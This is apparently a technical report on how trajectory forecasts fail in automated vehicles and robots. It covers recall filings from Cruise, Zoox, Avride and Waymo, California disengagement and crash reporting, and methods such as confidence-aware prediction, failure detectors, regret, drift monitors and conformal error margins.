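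Weighting both outcomes by probability does not help if the probability is wrong. If the forecast puts $q$ at 0.95 when the true value is 0.6, the filter calculates an expected harm of 50 for braking and 6 for swerving, and swerves. A filter that compared only the worst outcome of each action would brake for any $q$, because braking results in an impact of at most 7.3 m/s. It would still need a forecast that included both behaviours, and predictors often omit possible outcomes.

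In Cruise's left turn, braking relied on the forecast because stopping in the junction was safe only if the other vehicle turned. Suppose the robotaxi would have cleared the junction ahead of a vehicle going straight if it had kept moving at 5 m/s, which the damage to its rear end makes plausible. If the other vehicle had turned, its speed would have been at most 8.3 m/s, so a right-angle collision with the moving robotaxi would have had a closing speed of at most about 9.7 m/s. If the robotaxi stopped and the vehicle went straight, the impact speed would be 18 m/s. By the same measure of harm, stopping was the better choice only if the probability of a right turn exceeded about 77%.

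This estimate depends on the assumed corner radius and robotaxi speed, but it weakens Cruise's claim that its software chose the less severe risk. If the other driver had actually turned right, they would have had to slow down, so the collision the reflexive planner braked to avoid would probably have been milder than the one that happened.

### Braking with somebody behind

In the driveway table, braking is never worse than continuing, because there is no traffic behind the robotaxi. Two motorcycle crashes in April 2024 show the risk of braking with traffic behind. Both involved Zoox test vehicles with a safety driver on board, and both riders were injured, according to Claims Journal (2025).

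Zoox described both crashes to NHTSA. In Las Vegas on 24 April, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the vehicle from behind. In San Francisco four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes approached the test vehicle fast from behind and crossed from its left side to its right. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the rear of the vehicle. The anticipated collision was probably with the motorcycle. If so, braking would have been the wrong response even if the forecast had been correct, as in the merging example.

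In an invented example, a motorcyclist follows 10 m behind a car, both at 15 m/s. The car brakes at 6 m/s² for a threat that isn't there, and the rider brakes equally hard one second later. By then the gap has shrunk to 7 m and the motorcycle is 6 m/s faster than the car. That difference stays the same while both brake, so the motorcycle hits the car at 6 m/s about 1.2 s later. If the car had braked at 3 m/s² and the rider had responded in the same way, the gap would never have fallen below 7 m. A filter that brakes at full strength for every doubtful threat therefore shifts some of the risk to the people behind, and a motorcyclist has much less protection than someone in a car.

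NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, and Zoox filed recall 25E-019, covering 258 vehicles, in March 2025. The agency concluded in its closing summary, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused an injury. The agency doesn't describe the two collisions that happened outside April 2024, so something other than a wrong forecast may have caused them.

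Zoox told NHTSA during the investigation that neither braking fault amounted to a defect, because the situations were unlikely and the harm was low. It also reported no further occurrences after 28 April 2024. The low likelihood is plausible, but three injuries in four collisions don't fit well with the claim of low harm.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. Cruise gives three possible reasons: a wrong forecast of the follower's path, less precise sensing at close range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. It doesn't say how often each one caused the braking.

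NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports that the agency analysed 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. The 7,632 events include justified braking, so they don't show how often the software braked unnecessarily. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), Cruise counted eight collisions that might be related and disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. It also told the agency that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. Cruise didn't include the data in the report, and even if the overall rate is low, it could still be high when a motorcycle is close behind.

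The Zoox and Cruise crashes show that Uber had good reason to worry about false alarms, although suppressing braking, as it did in Tempe, was a bad remedy. Ordinary cars can also have false alarms, even without forecasting what a driver intends. Hyundai recalled 421,078 cars because their collision-avoidance system could brake too early, according to The Brake Report. The front camera software was too sensitive to objects ahead.

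### Later recalls, to November 2026

Some later recalls describe unnecessary manoeuvres, but companies rarely trace them to a forecast. The closest match comes from Avride, which tests automated cars in Dallas and Austin with an operator on board. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), filed in August for 223 vehicles, states that the company's software could steer abruptly in response to a developing conflict and enter a neighbouring lane without leaving enough room for the vehicle there. Such a swerve can avoid one road user and hit another, and the driveway table doesn't include that second road user.

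Avride attributes the fault to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which could mean a wrong forecast, a planning error or both. Its updates restricted sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software detected a potential conflict. When NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2026, it counted 16 crashes and one injury. These crashes also involved other driving errors, so the count doesn't measure the harm done by swerving.

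Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers 62 times its vehicles unnecessarily crossed a lane line at or near an intersection, sometimes stopping in front of oncoming traffic. The causes Zoox lists are mislabelled double-parked vehicles, route changes and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. Zoox identifies no forecasting error and reports no collisions.

A forecast contributed to a Waymo recall over cars that stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights were off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this behavior to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the road. Waymo reports 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

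Waymo's updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for the bus, a change that does not depend on a better forecast. The fix may not have been enough. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it on 6 November 2026, and most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Either the fix failed or the forecast was only one of several causes.

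## What disengagement and crash reports can show

Crash investigations and recall filings describe individual forecast errors but not how often such errors happen. The largest public source on frequency is California's collection of disengagement reports. From 2014, the state required companies testing automated vehicles on its roads to report disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual control. Companies filed 14,778 of these reports for 2022 and 2023 and attributed about a quarter of the disengagements to a wrong prediction of another road user, but that share is a poor measure of how often predictors fail.

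### Who named the cause

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the old rules required a company to report a disengagement if the automated system detected a failure or if safety required the test driver to take over immediately. The form recorded the date, the vehicle, the type of road and who initiated the disengagement. The cause went into a free-text field, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) supplied no list of causes. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, explain that test drivers wrote these descriptions using prompts from their companies, and that some prompts changed between 2022 and 2023.

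A test driver can see that the car isn't slowing for a pedestrian, but may not know why. The predictor may have forecast that she would wait, the perception software may have missed her, or the planner may have been about to brake. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly notes that planning failures can start with bad sensor data. Engineers could trace the cause in the car's logs, but outsiders can't trace it from the DMV's data, because the form had no field for the forecast.

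Some companies did name prediction as a cause of disengagements. An early Waymo report listed "incorrect behavior prediction of other traffic participants" alongside "perception discrepancy" and "recklessly behaving road user", according to Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements*. These labels overlap. When a driver runs a red light, he is behaving recklessly, and the predictor has probably also wrongly forecast that he would stop.

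### How much of the total comes from Apple

Khan and colleagues, working for the US Department of Transportation, made the most detailed attempt to sort the reports by cause. The reports contained only 238 different descriptions in 2022 and 304 in 2023, because companies reuse stock sentences. The researchers read each description, put it in one of seven categories, and counted the reports in each category. Prediction was the largest category, with 24% of the reports that gave a cause, compared with 21% for planning and 17% for perception.

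They also summarise two earlier studies of the California reports, which sorted the causes differently:

| Reports from | Reports analysed | Prediction | Perception | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | 5,731 | no category | 21% | 35% |
| 2021 | over 2,500 | part of "world model" (50%) | part of "world model" | 43% |
| 2022 | 8,151 | 19% | 21% | 29% |
| 2023 | 6,466 | 31% | 13% | 8% |

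The 2021 percentages are shares of the cases in which the system performed inadequately without an outright fault. "World model" in that study includes wrong maps and missed objects as well as wrong forecasts.

The jump in prediction between 2022 and 2023 mostly reflects Apple's reports rather than predictors in general. Apple filed 5,982 of the 2022 reports and 3,194 of the 2023 reports, and Khan and colleagues put 25% and 60% of them under prediction. Apple therefore accounts for roughly 1,500 of the 1,534 prediction reports from all companies in 2022, and roughly 1,900 of the 1,980 in 2023. All other companies filed about 5,600 reports over the two years, and only about 2% of those were attributed to prediction.

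Apple's planning share fell from 32% to 8% in the same period. The drop could reflect changes in its software or routes, or only a new stock sentence in its reports. The shares at other companies are just as hard to interpret. Prediction accounts for about half of Zoox's reports in both years, but Zoox filed only 21 reports in 2022 and four in 2023. Of Waymo's 163 reports in 2022, 45% fell under perception and 54% under control, which leaves almost nothing for prediction. Waymo's forecasts seem unlikely to have been nearly faultless, so its drivers or engineers probably described prediction failures in other terms.

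The researchers' categories add to the uncertainty. They counted "failure to yield" as a planning problem, but a car may fail to yield because its predictor forecast that the other driver would wait. Failures to yield made up 12% of reports in 2022 and 1% in 2023. The researchers also used a large language model to sort the 2023 reports, giving it examples from 2022. Its labels matched the human coding on 95% of reports but on at most 78% of distinct descriptions, so it did well mainly on the descriptions that companies repeat.

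Other studies don't settle how many disengagements come from prediction errors. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, used a language model to analyse the reports from 2014 to 2020. They attributed more than 75% of disengagements to errors in perception, localisation and mapping, planning or control, but didn't list prediction separately. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites a study that attributed 41% to planning, but that study counted errors about the car's own location as planning errors. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used automatic clustering on the 2023 reports. Over half of them fell into one broad cluster about unsafe decisions, and incorrect prediction appeared as a category only after that cluster was split again.

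### Takeovers that hide the outcome

Test drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023. Their instructions were to take over if they had any doubt, which is sensible on a public road, but taking over interrupts the event before anyone can check the forecast. For example, the system may correctly forecast that a pedestrian walking briskly to the kerb will wait there, but the driver may take over before the pedestrian stops and report a prediction error. If a car instead brakes sharply because of a wrong forecast that someone would cross, the driver may let it finish braking, and there may be no disengagement to report.

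Waymo tried to filter out unnecessary takeovers by simulating what would have happened without them and excluding those that would have ended harmlessly. But the simulation also needs a forecast of what other road users would have done. If that forecast makes the same mistake as the car's predictor, the simulation may classify a real threat that the predictor missed as harmless and remove it from the record.

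The disengagement reports were also incomplete. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched California's disengagement reports from 2015 to 2019 with the state's crash reports, and found disengagements that companies had recorded only in the crash reports. Of 41 disengagements connected with crashes, the study attributed none to perception, hardware or software. But it had to build its categories from the companies' descriptions, and one category, reckless road users, could again include people whose behaviour the predictor got wrong.

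According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, the last period with annual disengagement reports. Nearly half of these miles were driverless, with nobody on board to take over. Companies didn't have to report disengagements for vehicles operating commercially under a deployment permit. Waymo, which held such a permit, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Once a company's cars are good enough to work without a driver, disengagement reports therefore no longer cover its best-tested driving.

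### A falling rate with the same predictor

Let $s$ be the share of test miles on city streets, $e_s$ and $e_f$ the number of dangerous forecast errors per mile on streets and freeways, and $p$ the share of those errors in which the driver takes over. Ignoring all other causes, the number of disengagements per mile is

$$r=p\,[\,s\,e_s+(1-s)\,e_f\,].$$

Only the street and freeway error rates, $e_s$ and $e_f$, describe the predictor. A hypothetical company's predictor makes one dangerous error per 1,000 street miles and one per 10,000 freeway miles. In its first year, the company drives 100,000 miles, 80% of them on streets. The predictor makes 82 errors, the drivers take over in half of them, and the company reports 41 disengagements.

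The next year the company drives the same distance, but only 20% of those miles are on streets, which brings the errors down to 28. The drivers have got used to the car and now take over in a quarter of these cases, so the company reports seven disengagements. Its cars now travel about 14,000 miles between disengagements instead of 2,400, although the predictor hasn't changed.

A disengagement rate can fall even if forecasts don't improve. *Safety Case Templates* warns that drivers may take over less as they come to trust a car. Where cars are tested can also change. The share of disengagements that happened on streets fell from about 60% in 2022 to 24% in 2023, partly because different companies were testing. A rising rate is also ambiguous. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers* (2026), an advocacy group's tally, shows Nuro dropping from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in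 2025. Nuro's forecasts may have got worse, or it may have moved to harder streets. The same tally gives 19,234 miles for Waymo and 60,682 for Zoox, but Zoox's figure is based on only 20 disengagements. The DMV warned that these reports were not meant for comparing companies.

### The 2026 rules

California dropped disengagement reports when it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed precautionary takeovers with real failures. Companies must now report system failures that make a test driver take over, hard braking by the automated system, vehicles stuck in traffic lanes, and miles driven. These requirements begin 120 days after the rules take effect, so by late 2026 the new reports can cover only a few months.

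It is doubtful whether they will record forecast errors any better. A reportable failure is a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably, so a predictor that runs as designed but mispredicts one pedestrian's movement may not qualify. After Cruise's October 2023 crash, for instance, Exponent found no hardware or software fault, even though the forecast was wrong. If a company does report such an error, the California DMV's rule text lists "type of software issue" and "actions of other road users" among the causes, but not prediction. However, companies can no longer leave out failures that a simulation classes as harmless, and they must now describe the cause in enough detail for a non-technical reader.

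The braking reports could be more useful for finding false threats, because they don't depend on a driver's decision to intervene. A company must report any braking above 5 m/s² that lasts at least half a second and slows the vehicle by at least 3 m/s. It must also give the type, distance and closing speed of the object that triggered the braking. But it doesn't have to say whether the object then entered the car's path, so justified and unnecessary braking can look the same. The requirement also covers only test vehicles on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, and Cruise's left-turn crash involved a road with a 25 mph limit.

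Another law will expand reporting again. Most of its requirements start in July 2028, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

### Crash reports and recall filings

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order, and California now requires the same reports in the same format. The crash reports cover driverless and commercial operation, which the disengagement reports mostly left out. The California State Assembly counted 927 crashes in the 12 months before June 2026.

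The reports record the circumstances of a crash much better than its cause. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reviewed the data for Los Angeles County, where Waymo reported 69 crashes in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October. The newspaper could sort these crashes by injury, by the other party and by what the Waymo car was doing, but not by whether the software had made a wrong forecast. Waymo also had more cars on the road each year, so the rising count doesn't mean its software got worse.

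In 82 of the 186 crashes in 2026, the Waymo car was stopped. Most of these crashes were probably other drivers' mistakes, but a car can also be stopped because of its own forecast, as the Cruise car was in the left-turn crash. Rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022, are also hard to interpret. The automated cars may have braked unnecessarily, or they may have braked for good reason in front of inattentive drivers.

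Statewide counts have the same limitation. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports 572 crashes in California in 2026 by 19 November, 536 of them involving Waymo. The DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways that month because, it said, the cars kept driving into active construction zones, a problem that can't be identified from the crash total.

The DMV can ask for more after a collision, including sensor information, steering and braking commands, and video with the tracked objects marked. Forecasts aren't on the rule's list, but the rule allows other requests. Companies must also keep, for three years, the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. Engineers with the same software version could run that data through the predictor again and compare the forecast with what happened.

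Recall filings come closest to identifying the error, as the Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cases show. They can also contain causes that the other records would miss. In 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a sign. According to the recall filing, the software mistook tiny rounding differences for a location error, which made the automated system shut down less than 2.5 s before impact. But a filing exists only when the company or NHTSA treats a problem as a safety defect. Companies usually don't file a recall for a wrong forecast followed by a near miss, or for an error they fix in a routine update before anyone notices a pattern.

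None of these records show how often a predictor had to forecast the movement of a road user whose path could cross the car's. Without that number, even a complete list of forecast errors wouldn't give an error rate. Companies could calculate the error rate from their logs by comparing each stored forecast with where the road user went.

### Robots among pedestrians

California's disengagement reports and the federal crash counts cover motor vehicles, so they do not identify forecast errors by delivery robots on pavements or service robots in hospitals. Crash reporting would suit these robots poorly anyway, because a slow robot that misjudges a pedestrian may only brush against her or make her step into the road. A robot that freezes on a narrow pavement may block a wheelchair user without any collision.

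California's new reports on stuck vehicles are the closest thing to a record of freezing. They cover driverless vehicles that stop in a traffic lane and need a person to drive or retrieve them. Companies must report how long the vehicle stood there and how it was moved, but they don't have to say why it stopped. Trautman's cafeteria runs are better evidence on robots among pedestrians, because he knew both the total number of runs and how many went wrong. But they were supervised trials in one building, so they can't show how often incidents happen when robots work unattended on city pavements.

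## Detecting during operation that a forecast no longer fits

During a drive, a vehicle's computer can compare its forecasts with what road users actually do, a comparison engineers can also make afterwards from stored forecasts. If a pedestrian departs from her forecast, the safety filter can widen the forecast, slow the vehicle or start the fallback manoeuvre. But the error shows only after she has moved, and the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime.

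### Model confidence

Fisac and colleagues, who flew a quadcopter around a walking person, had the robot estimate how well its predictor explained that person's movements. The predictor assumes that people choose an action $u$ at position $x$ with probability

$$P(u\mid x;\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{\tilde u}e^{\beta Q(x,\tilde u)}},$$

where $Q$ scores how well the action serves an assumed goal. For someone walking to a point $g$, the score is

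$$Q(x,u)=-\lVert u\rVert-\lVert x+u-g\rVert,$$

which is minus the length of the step and minus the distance that remains after it. A step straight towards the goal saves as much distance as it uses, and any detour lowers the score.

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the score affects the choice. Suppose a pedestrian's assumed goal is 10 m along the pavement and she steps 45 cm sideways, towards the road. This step scores 0.46 less than a step of the same length towards the goal. At $\beta=10$ the sideways step is 1% as likely as the step towards the goal ($e^{-4.6}$), while at $\beta=0.05$ it is 98% as likely. At $\beta=0$ all actions are equally likely.

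Researchers usually call $\beta$ the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues call it model confidence, because someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly even if the robot's model, which doesn't contain the spill, explains her path badly. The robot keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates them by Bayes' rule after each observed action:

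$$b_{t+1}(\beta)=\frac{P(u_t\mid x_t;\beta)\,b_t(\beta)}{\sum_{\hat\beta}P(u_t\mid x_t;\hat\beta)\,b_t(\hat\beta)}.$$

Take just two values, with a probability of 0.9 on high confidence and 0.1 on low. The person then makes a movement that has probability 0.02 under high confidence and 0.4 under low confidence. The belief in low confidence becomes

$$\frac{0.4\times0.1}{0.4\times0.1+0.02\times0.9}\approx0.69,$$

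and a second movement of the same kind raises it to about 0.98.

Each surprising movement multiplies the odds of low confidence by 20, but earlier ordinary behaviour lowers those odds. If ten earlier observations had each been 4.5 times as likely under high confidence, low confidence would become more probable only after six surprising ones. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues therefore move the belief slightly back towards an even spread, so that old evidence counts for less.

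The predictor makes a forecast for each value of $\beta$ and weights each one by its current belief in that value. The forecast is a narrow band leading to the goal when confidence is high and spreads in all directions when it is low. The robot can also consider several possible goals and update its beliefs about the goal and $\beta$ together.

### The quadcopter experiment

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them past a simulated quadcopter. They compared a version that estimated its confidence with two versions that fixed it, at $\beta=0.05$ and $\beta=10$. When people walked straight to a goal on the robot's list, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a spill that the robot had no information about, the version that estimated its confidence almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed further away than both fixed versions and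 arrived sooner. When people visited two listed goals and then returned to their starting point, which wasn't on the list, all three versions came about equally close to the person, but the one that estimated its confidence was several seconds faster.

Permanently low confidence unexpectedly brought the quadcopter closer to people in the spill test, possibly because of the 1% limit on collision probability. The room was 3.66 m square, and the quadcopter counted as colliding if it entered a 30 cm square around the person. If a forecast spreads the person's position evenly over the floor, the chance that she is in any given 30 cm square is only 0.7%, which is below the limit, so the planner may fly anywhere. The real planner added a margin for flight errors, which raises this figure, but a very wide forecast can still make a filter with a probability threshold less cautious.

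The planner also estimated the probability of a collision along the whole path as the highest probability at any single moment. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. That is reasonable for a quadcopter with a planned speed of up to 0.25 m/s in each direction, since it loses little by reacting late. The recorded walkers couldn't react to the quadcopter, and the flight with a real quadcopter demonstrated the method without comparing it to another.

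### Faster robots and learned predictors

A later journal article by Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, applies the argument to other moving agents as well as people. Any model can give too little probability to what someone then does, so the article proposes that the robot's trust in a model should depend on the model's current accuracy. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses the article's version of the belief update, in which a person's goal and $\beta$ can both change over time. It runs 8,192 sampled paths in parallel on a graphics processor and produces about 125 forecasts per second for one person.

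Lu and colleagues then drove a robot at up to 1.1 m/s through a room with as many as five people in it. At first the robot was too cautious because the forecasts for several people covered most of the free floor. They changed the predictor to give fast movements almost no probability when the camera showed a person standing still. The robot could then get through, but the same change would remove the pedestrian's step off the kerb from a car's forecast. They also report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and a poor match between the model and real behaviour. The trials did not compare the method with fixed confidence, so they provide more evidence of speed than of safety.

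*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) applies the idea to the acceleration of other vehicles, where a large $\beta$ means low confidence. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies it to Trajectron++, a learned predictor. In one test scene, an automated car approaches a junction at 21 m/s with the right of way, and another car starts to enter early. The cars around that one stay behind the stop line, so Trajectron++ forecasts that it will stop too. With a confidence estimate, the automated car stops relying on the forecast as soon as the other car moves and detects the conflict 47.8 m before the stop line. Without one, it detects the conflict at 5.83 m and crashes despite full braking. With no brake delay, stopping at the line would take a deceleration of 4.6 m/s² from the first distance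 and 38 m/s² from the second, far more than tyres can provide.

The gain was so large because the predictor kept returning the wrong forecast long after the other car had started to move. The Tempe crash was similar. The pedestrian would have walked more than 4 m across the road between 5.2 s before impact and 2.1 s before impact, the last moment at which the car could have stopped within its limits. A monitor that kept the earlier positions, which Uber's predictor discarded, would almost certainly have detected this movement.

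### Errors that affect the planner

Many wrong forecasts need no response, such as one that fails to predict a car's turn away from the automated car's lane. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that picks out the harmful ones using the planner's cost, a number that rises as a situation becomes more dangerous or inconvenient.

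At each planning cycle, the predictor draws $M$ possible futures and the planner computes the cost of each. When the forecast time arrives, the detector ranks the actual cost among those $M$ costs and raises an alarm if it is higher than nearly all of them. A correctly forecast danger causes no alarm because the planner already allowed for it. The ranking takes less than 0.1 ms because the planner has to compute the costs anyway.

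Farid and colleagues tested this on 2,568 forecasts from 260 simulated scenarios. They looked at plots of each forecast and labelled 3.5% of the cases as containing a harmful error. These are the error rates at each detector's best setting:

| The detector raises an alarm when | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| the actual cost is high compared with the forecast costs | 8.4% | 7.9% |
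| the time to collision is short | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| a worst-case opponent could cause a collision | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| the observed movement was improbable under the forecast | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The last row shows that not every surprise should be treated as a danger. A confidence-aware predictor partly avoids this problem, because widening the forecast affects the vehicle only where the forecast reaches the planned path.

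Even the best detector would trigger mostly unnecessary braking. It would catch 83 of the roughly 90 harmful cases among the 2,568, but it would also flag about 208 of the other 2,478, so roughly seven in ten alarms would be false. The share of false alarms would be higher in ordinary driving, where harmful errors are presumably much rarer than the 3.5% here.

Farid and colleagues also prove bounds on both error rates. Call an outcome anomalous if its cost is in the top fraction $p$ of the forecast distribution, and let the alarm sound when at most $n$ of the $M$ forecast costs exceed the actual one. The probability of a false alarm is then at most

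$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}.$$

With $p=0.05$, $M=59$ and $n=0$, the sum is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. The bound on missed anomalies is one minus this sum, or 95.2%, which makes it almost uninformative. Farid and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the proof, and their measurements support that view, since both error rates were low at once. But when they set the detector to miss at most 5%, it missed 13.9% of the errors they had labelled. The bound applies to the top 5% of costs, which do not quite match what a person looking at the plots considers harmful.

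### Regret

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, judge a forecast error by how much it worsened the robot's decision. They take what the other road users actually did and ask how probable the planner would then have made each of the robot's options. Regret is the probability of the best option minus that of the option the robot took:

$$\text{Reg}=\max_a P(a\mid\text{what others did})-P(a_{\text{taken}}\mid\text{what others did}).$$

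The method uses probabilities because raw reward scores don't compare well between scenes. In one simulated scene, the robot expected a stopped truck to pull away and collided with it. In another, it swerved hard to avoid traffic at a junction. The two decisions were about equally bad by raw reward, at 11.4 and 11.7, but the probability-based scores were 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

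Among 96 simulated drives, those with the highest regret and those with the largest displacement error overlapped by only 35%. One drive had a large error only because the predictor kept forecasting that a faraway vehicle would change lanes. Farid and colleagues' measure flagged all 96. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the simulated drivers behaved so differently from those in the training data that the forecast costs were wrong everywhere. If so, the alarm was arguably correct, but a filter can't use an alarm that is always on to decide when to brake.

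Regret doesn't have this weakness because it relies on what others did instead of what the predictor expected, so the robot can compute it only afterwards. Nakamura and colleagues used regret to choose training data and left warnings during operation to future work. Retraining the predictor on the 20 drives with the highest regret reduced the collision cost in difficult new drives by 65%, compared with 33% for 20 random drives and 89% for all 76 available drives. These percentages are rough because the test used only three difficult drives.

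### Monitors for lasting changes

Snow or an unfamiliar city can make forecasts worse for hours, and a monitor can look for such a change in the running record of forecast errors. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) treats this as a trade-off between detection delay and false alarms. The classic method, called CUSUM, keeps a running score

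$$S_t=\max\Bigl(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\Bigr),$$

where $e_t$ is the latest error, $f$ describes errors in normal conditions and $g$ describes errors after the change. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait.

Normal forecast errors also vary with the surroundings, so a threshold that suits a motorway would cause constant alarms in a busy city centre. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) found that these errors fall into a low group and a high group, with the high group making up between 6% and 42% of errors, depending on the dataset and the predictor. The paper's monitor estimates which group the current error belongs to and adapts its threshold.

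Guo and Su's newer monitor, described in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), uses pairs of consecutive errors, so it can also detect changes in how the errors switch between the two groups. It took 17.5 time steps to detect a change, against 26.9 to 59.4 for five other methods with the same rate of false alarms. When set to catch 95% of the changes, it wrongly flagged 24% of normal cases on motorways and 39% in dense city traffic. Guo and Su made these changes artificially, shifting the observed tracks by up to 1 m as Zhang and colleagues did in their attacks, rather than recording a predictor in real snow.

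At ten steps per second, 17.5 steps take 1.75 s, and a car at 15 m/s travels 26 m in that time. There is a further delay because the average error of a 3 s forecast can't be computed until 3 s after the forecast is made. Such a monitor could reasonably be used to reduce a car's speed for the rest of a snowy trip, but it reacts too slowly to help with one pedestrian.

### Detection at the kerb

The car in the kerb example can stop in time only if the brake command comes within 0.12 s of the pedestrian's first step, and its filter runs every 0.3 s. Suppose her first two observed movements have the probabilities from the Bayes example. If the filter brakes when the belief in low confidence reaches 0.69, the command comes 0.3 s after she sets off and the car hits her at 5.7 m/s. With a threshold of 0.98, the command comes after 0.6 s and the car hits her at 9.3 m/s.

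A faster cycle has limited benefit because the evidence comes from how far the pedestrian has moved. She moves 7.5 cm in 50 ms. If the tracker's positions are uncertain by 20 cm, she has to walk for about 0.13 s before her movement can be distinguished from tracking error, and the car still hits her, though at only 1.7 m/s.

If detection takes two 0.3 s cycles, the car travels 9 m before it commands braking. It can then stop short of the pedestrian only if it is at least 32 m away when she steps out. A filter that extends her measured velocity would command braking after one cycle. Using model confidence therefore allows earlier braking only when the ordinary forecast fails to follow her movement, as in the stop-sign scene.

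### Movements the model leaves out

Low confidence spreads probability more evenly over the actions in the model but does not add new actions. In Fisac and colleagues' model, people either stand still or walk at about 1 m/s. At that speed, the pedestrian at the kerb needs 2 s to cover the 2 m to the car's path. The front of the car passes her after 1.7 s, and the rear of a 4.5 m car passes just before she gets there. Even at $\beta=0$, the forecast would not stop the car, although at her real speed of 1.5 m/s she is in its path after 1.3 s. Fisac and colleagues adjust the walking speed with a running average of recent measurements, but that can help only once she is moving.

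Updating $\beta$ with Bayes' rule can't reveal that an action is missing from the model. A missing action has probability zero for every value of $\beta$, so the update divides zero by zero. In practice, software would match the movement to the nearest action on its list, so a person who starts running might look like one who is walking normally.

### What to do on weak evidence

Some pedestrians at a kerb shift their weight towards the road and then stay where they are. If ten do this for every one who steps out, a filter that brakes fully after one surprising observation will brake unnecessarily ten times out of eleven, each time putting anyone following closely at risk.

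The filter could instead brake gently at first, for example at 3 m/s² after the first surprising observation and 6 m/s² after the second. If the pedestrian does step out, the car hits her at 7.7 m/s, a speed between those for braking fully at once and for waiting. If she only shifted her weight and the filter releases the brakes at the next cycle, the car has slowed by 0.9 m/s.

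## Error margins calibrated from data

A monitor reacts only after a forecast has started to go wrong. Engineers can also measure beforehand how large forecast errors usually are and have the safety filter allow for that much error from the start. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing this error margin so that the actual error stays within it with a guaranteed probability, however good or bad the predictor is.

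### How the margin is computed

Engineers set aside $n$ recorded trajectories that played no part in training the predictor. They run the predictor on each one and note the largest distance between the forecast and the road user's actual position at any moment within the horizon. They then sort these errors from smallest to largest. If $\delta$ is the share of misses they are willing to accept, the margin $C$ is the error with rank

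$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil.$$

With $n=199$ and $\delta=0.05$, the rank is $200\times0.95=190$, so the margin is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 m, the filter treats everything within 0.8 m of each forecast position as possibly occupied.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the new trajectory and the 199 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent recordings of the same traffic satisfy this. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks, and in 190 of them it is no larger than the margin. Therefore

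$$P(\text{new error}\le C)\ge1-\delta.$$

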